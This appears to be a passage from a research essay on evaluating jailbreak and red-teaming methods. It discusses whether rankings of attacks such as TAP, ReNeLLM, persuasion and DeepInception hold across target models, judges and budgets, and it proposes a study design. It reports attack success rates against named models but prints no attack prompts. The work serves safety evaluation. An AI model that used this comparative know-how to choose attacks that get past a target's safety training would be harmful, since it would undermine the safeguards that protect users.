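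A correlation from eight methods is imprecise. Correlations between unrelated rankings of eight items average zero with a standard deviation of 0.38, so 0.33 is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one. Across all ten pairs of HarmBench targets, the correlations range from 0.29 to 0.98 and average 0.61, close to the 0.67 between JailbreakBench rankings by ASR after one call and after 100 calls. In these data, changing the target changes the ranking about as much as a hundredfold change in budget.

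The cap of 100 calls makes the order on hard targets fragile. Six of the eight averages for gpt-oss-120b lie between 78.8 and 100, and GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN-Turbo differ by less than one call. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. Best-of-N has no attacker model, so its results should be the same in both sets of HarmBench tables, one for each attacker model, but its ASR on gpt-oss-20b is 92.0% in one and 85.5% in the other. With the second attacker model, GPTFuzzer is listed as averaging 61.4 calls against gpt-oss-120b on JailbreakBench and succeeding on 3% of requests. This is impossible, because the 97% that failed used 100 calls each. The calculations above use only the tables for the first attacker model, which contain no such contradictions.

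An attack's rank can also barely change when its ASR changes a lot. DeepInception's ASR falls from 56.5% on the smaller Llama model to 3.5% on the larger one, but its rank among the 11 attacks only drops from tenth to eleventh.

ReNeLLM's first-place ranking does not hold consistently on newer models. He and colleagues later tested ReNeLLM on several models, using 100 requests per model, 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as the judge. TAP beat it by 50% to 31% on GPT-5 and by 43% to 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ReNeLLM won by 54% to 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing one step from the researchers' own attack lowered its ASR from 85% to 49% on GPT-5 but raised it from 46% to 57% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rise is only about 1.6 standard errors, but the step clearly did not help on Claude as it did on GPT-5.

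### Models that differ only in their training run

The high correlation between the two Llama models suggests that rankings might hold within a family. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested models that were much more closely related. They started with three billion-parameter base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, and the three differed only in the random seed of the pretraining run. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

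Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier recorded whether each answer was a refusal. Some of the prompts combine harmful requests with 91 attack templates, so the researchers could rank the templates on each model. The table compares three kinds of model pair, and its last column shows how often a template that led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model fell behind it on the other.

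| What differs between the two models | Best template stays best | Corrected rank correlation of templates | Lead of 10–20 points reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 67% | 0.98 | 2.2% |
| Pretraining seed | 27% | 0.74 | 25.3% |
| Pretraining seed and data | not reported | 0.71 | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run on the same data changes the ranking of the templates almost as much as a run on different data. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between pretraining runs, compared with 0.05% when only the order of the safety examples changed.

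The correlations in the table include a correction for sampling noise. With only 20 responses per prompt, two rankings of the same model would differ somewhat by chance, so the raw correlation between two models understates their agreement. To find out by how much, Chang and colleagues ranked the templates on a model's odd-numbered responses and again on its even-numbered ones. If those two rankings have a correlation c, a ranking from all 20 responses has an estimated reliability of 2c/(1 + c). The corrected correlation between models A and B is

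raw correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If c is 0.90 for both models, the reliability is 1.8/1.9 = 0.947, and a raw correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.74 after correction. The actual reliabilities were between 0.909 and 0.990, so the correction is small, and noise cannot explain the gap between 0.98 and 0.74.

Rankings by ESS per query would need a larger correction. The estimate of τ from 1,000 attempts can easily be off by 44%, as in the two-state chain. Suppose the methods' true scores typically differ by a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of 0.69 on a logarithmic scale. The reliability is then about 0.69²/(0.69² + 0.44²) = 0.71. If each method had the same true score on two targets, the measured scores would still have a correlation of only about 0.71, and an uncorrected comparison would wrongly suggest that the ranking depended on the target.

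Chang and colleagues also replaced the data used in safety training, for one of the 25 sets of pretraining data, and compared how often each prompt got past the models. The corrected correlation over prompts was 0.56 between models with the same base model but different safety data, and about 0.81 between models with different pretraining runs but the same safety data. Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which prompts worked than a new pretraining run did, so developers who update a deployed model probably shouldn't assume that an old ranking still holds after new safety training.

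The study tested small models with fixed templates, so it provides no direct evidence about attackers that react to the target's responses. The classifier also misses many refusals. It put the average share of prompts answered at 53%, which an audit corrected to 28%. To check the main pattern, the researchers themselves labeled 1,200 responses from four models, and models that shared a pretraining run again agreed more closely.

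### More attacks and stronger targets

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran all of them on ten target models, with the same requests and the same GPT-4o judge. They report that the models differed sharply in robustness and were vulnerable to different attacks. Even with settings chosen to match each paper, their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, so small gaps between published rates are poor grounds for ranking attacks.

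However, each attack kept its default settings, so the attacks did not have equal budgets. Unequal budgets can reverse the ranking of two attacks from one target to another, even if their relative strength per query stays the same. Suppose attack A makes one query with a 90% chance of success, and attack B makes 100 independent queries with a 2% chance each. A's overall success rate is 90% and B's is 87%. On a target where every query is one-tenth as likely to succeed, A's rate falls to 9% and B's to 18%, so B leads even though A is still 45 times as likely to succeed on any one query.

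In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, but ran only two kinds of attack in full against all three. A panel of five language models judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
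| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 2.8 | 12 | 1.15 |

Tree search has the highest ASR on every target, so the ranking by ASR holds. The ranking by hits per query could still differ between targets, because the ratio between the two rates varies tenfold. If persuasion uses one query per request, it gets more hits per query than tree search whenever the average search uses more queries than the ratio in the last row. A failed search normally goes through three levels, with several candidate prompts at each, so persuasion almost certainly wins on Fable 5.1 and probably on Opus 4.8. On Fable 5 it wins only if the average search uses more than 12 queries.

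On requests about child safety, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, while that of persuasion rose from 0.1% to 4.6%. But the attacker model and the model that scored candidates during tree search also changed between the two rounds of testing, which may explain some of the difference between the Fable models.

### Judges and scoring rules

Changing the judge can partly reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three targets in three ways. Low-resource-language attacks came first when success meant the absence of listed refusal phrases, and last when a Qwen3 model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. Persuasion rose from seventh to first with the same change. We calculate a Spearman correlation of −0.46 between these two rankings, which are based on average ASR over the three targets.

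The phrase list was clearly wrong in some cases. Of 50 responses from Vicuna to the low-resource-language attacks, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful help. The Qwen3 judge has not been independently validated in this setting, so its ranking may also be wrong.

With the Qwen3 judge held fixed, the attacks' ranking still depends on the target model. Across the eight attacks, the rank correlation is −0.28 between Llama 2 and Vicuna, 0.23 between Vicuna and Qwen3-8B, and 0.54 between Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B. DeepInception ranks first on Llama 2 with an ASR of 30% but seventh on Vicuna with 32%, because most of the other attacks worked much better on Vicuna. The attacks had unequal budgets and each rate comes from 50 requests, so the exact correlations mean little.

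In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues give conditions for comparing such rates. They distinguish the observed success rate from the underlying probability it estimates. That probability depends on a distribution of harmful requests, a definition of success, and a rule for combining attempts. A comparison is meaningful if it has *conceptual coherence*, meaning that comparing the underlying probabilities would answer the question, and *measurement validity*, meaning that the observed rates estimate those probabilities well.

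Their example of incoherence is a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. For the first attack, a request counted as broken if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second attack was allowed only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per response has a 98% chance of at least one in 392, so we cannot tell from these rates which attack is better. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high sampling temperature and broke 83% of them. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored less than 60%.

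Two ESS scores are comparable only if they share a test function, a prompt distribution and a rule for counting queries.

On measurement validity, the central problem is that a judge's error rates can differ between targets. Let α be the true success rate, u the share of harmful responses that the judge recognizes, and v the share of harmless responses that it wrongly calls harmful. The expected observed rate is

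uα + v(1 − α)

Suppose α is 50% on two targets. The observed rate is 60% on the first, where u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, and 46% on the second, where u = 0.76 and v = 0.16. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each target and each attack, and correcting the rates where the errors differ.

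Judge errors affect τ as well. If they are independent from one attempt to the next, they act as noise that hides the similarity between neighboring attempts. For a true hit rate h and an observed rate h′, every autocorrelation is multiplied by

(u − v)² · h(1 − h) / [h′(1 − h′)]

In the two-state chain with a hit rate of 10% and τ = 19, a judge with u = 0.9 and v = 0.1 would report a hit rate of 18%. The factor is 0.39, so τ falls to 8.0 and ESS per query more than doubles, from 0.053 to 0.125, even though the judge is worse. The higher score is correct for the average verdict, but that average is no longer the true hit rate. A judge that repeats its mistakes on similar prompts would raise the score less, or even lower it.

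The strictness of the judge can also change which target looks safer. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 had the lowest rate of confirmed harm however many of the five judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough (10.4% against 9.9% with one vote), but a lower rate when three or more were required (1.4% against 4.1% with all five).

A ranking can reverse when the estimates stay the same and only the penalty for error changes. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with Wu and Hilton's method, which recombines parts of a model's internal activations to create extra samples, by using both to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from three small models. Splitting did better on all three models when the penalty was the squared error of the log probability, but Wu and Hilton's method did better under the Itakura–Saito loss.

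For a true probability q and an estimate p, the Itakura–Saito loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, while the squared error of the logarithm is the same for both. The older method tends to overestimate, so the Itakura–Saito loss penalizes it lightly. Penalizing underestimates more heavily may be right for a tester who fears missing a dangerous failure. ESS cannot account for this preference because it is based on variance, which treats errors in both directions alike.

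### Why τ should vary with the target

I found no measurements of τ for a single red-teaming method on several targets, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding. The examples use invented numbers.

A Metropolis–Hastings sampler that moves only between prompts that the target answers harmfully rejects more proposals when the target refuses more of the edited prompts. If each step replaces the current topic with an independent draw with probability ε and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the topic's lag-one correlation is 1 − ε, and τ = (2 − ε)/ε.

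A method that proposes small edits to a prompt might change the topic in one of ten accepted moves, while a method that proposes large changes might do so in every accepted move. A strict target model refuses more prompts from both methods, but this affects the large changes more because they keep less of what made the earlier prompt work.

| Target | Small edits accepted | τ with small edits | Large changes accepted | τ with large changes |
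|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 80% | 24 | 30% | 5.7 |
| Strict | 40% | 49 | 2% | 99 |

Large changes are about four times as efficient as small ones on the permissive target but half as efficient on the strict one, so a ranking made on either target would be wrong for the other.

Refusals can also make it harder for a search to move from one kind of failure to another. If that move takes three accepted edits in a row, cutting the acceptance rate from 50% to 5% makes it 1,000 times rarer. Methods that can make the move by jumping or restarting would lose much less efficiency than one that relies on small edits.

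A stricter target can lower τ, because an attacker that keeps editing whether or not its prompts succeed may have shorter runs of hits. In the two-state chain with τ = 19, runs of misses average 100 attempts and runs of hits average 11. Suppose that on a stricter target these averages are 1,000 and two. The hit rate falls from 10% to 0.2%, but τ for the hit indicator also falls, to 3.0. ESS per query therefore rises from 0.053 to 0.33, which makes the method appear six times as efficient even though its hits are 50 times rarer.

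The performance of methods that learn from the target's answers may depend on how the target refuses. AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy partly by looking at the last response, succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 16% of those to gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' uniform refusals gave it little information to learn from. If so, rewording the refusals alone could change both its hit rate and its τ.

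In Franco's data, refusal behavior varies widely between closely related models. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76% and Fable 5 in only 56%. Among attempts that drew a response, tree search had almost equal success rates on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (10.1% and 9.7%), while the rates for persuasion remained far apart (3.1% and 0.7%). Failure to answer therefore accounts for most of the difference between these two models under tree search, but little of it under persuasion. This is the kind of uneven effect that would change a ranking, although the data do not measure τ.

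### A study that could test it

The natural design runs every method on every target with the same requests, attacker model, test function and rule for counting queries. ESS would have to be meaningful for each method, as it is for samplers with different proposals, splitting methods and attackers frozen after training. All the methods should use the same prompt distribution, restricted to the same definition of a hit, and either sample from it or reweight their attempts to match it. The failure distribution will still differ between targets, because they fail on different prompts.

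The targets should include several model families, successive versions of one model, and a few models that differ only in their training run. Chang and colleagues' models would suit the last group because their weights have been released. Without such models, a tester could not tell whether a change in ranking came from a model's design or from random variation between training runs.

Let e be the ESS per query in one repetition of the experiment. A standard way to separate the sources of variation is

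log e = average + method effect + target effect + interaction + error

The method effect is how efficient a method is over all targets, and the target effect is how easy a target is to sample from with any method. Only the interaction, the part specific to one method on one target, can change the true order of the methods. If V_M is the variance of the method effects and V_I that of the interactions, the expected correlation between the methods' true log scores on two targets is roughly

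V_M / (V_M + V_I)

With standard deviations of 0.7 for methods and 0.5 for interactions, this is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.25) = 0.66.

Repeating the experiment on one target reduces the error but not the interaction. With T targets and R repetitions on each, the difference between two methods' average log scores has a standard error of

√[2(V_I/T + V_E/(TR))]

where V_E is the error variance of one repetition. Suppose V_I is 0.25 and V_E is 0.16. Twenty repetitions on one target give a standard error of 0.72, a factor of two in efficiency. Two repetitions on each of ten targets use the same number of runs and give 0.26, a factor of 1.3. For a ranking meant to apply to other models, additional targets are therefore much more valuable than additional repetitions.

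Each method still needs repeated chains on every target, started from varied prompts. Testing six methods on ten targets, with 20 requests and ten chains of 1,000 attempts per request, would take 12 million attempts, not counting setup. That is a lot for a commercial interface but feasible with small open models. With ten chains on one request, the estimated variance of the chain averages has a relative error of about 47%. Pooling 20 requests reduces this to about 11%, if τ is similar across requests and the chain averages are roughly normally distributed. On very resistant targets, many chains would contain no hits, and it may be impossible to rank the methods.

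The study should publish an interval for each method's rank as well as its score. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) did this for attacks that retrain a model, and found with 95% confidence that one method was among the top two against Claude 3 Haiku. To support claims about new targets, the study should compute its intervals by resampling targets, requests and chains. He and colleagues resampled only requests, so their intervals leave out the variation from rerunning a randomized attack and from disagreement between judges.

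Testers could score the saved responses with a second judge without querying the target again. But if the method uses the judge's scores to choose its prompts, a different judge would have led it to different prompts, and testers can measure that effect only with a new run.

The most direct test of the ranking would be to leave out one target, rank the methods on the others, and check whether the top-ranked method also wins on the one left out. The researchers would repeat this for every target. With six methods, a random guess would be right one time in six. The 27% and 67% from Chang and colleagues give a rough sense of scale, but their study had 91 templates to choose from, and picking the best of six methods should be easier.
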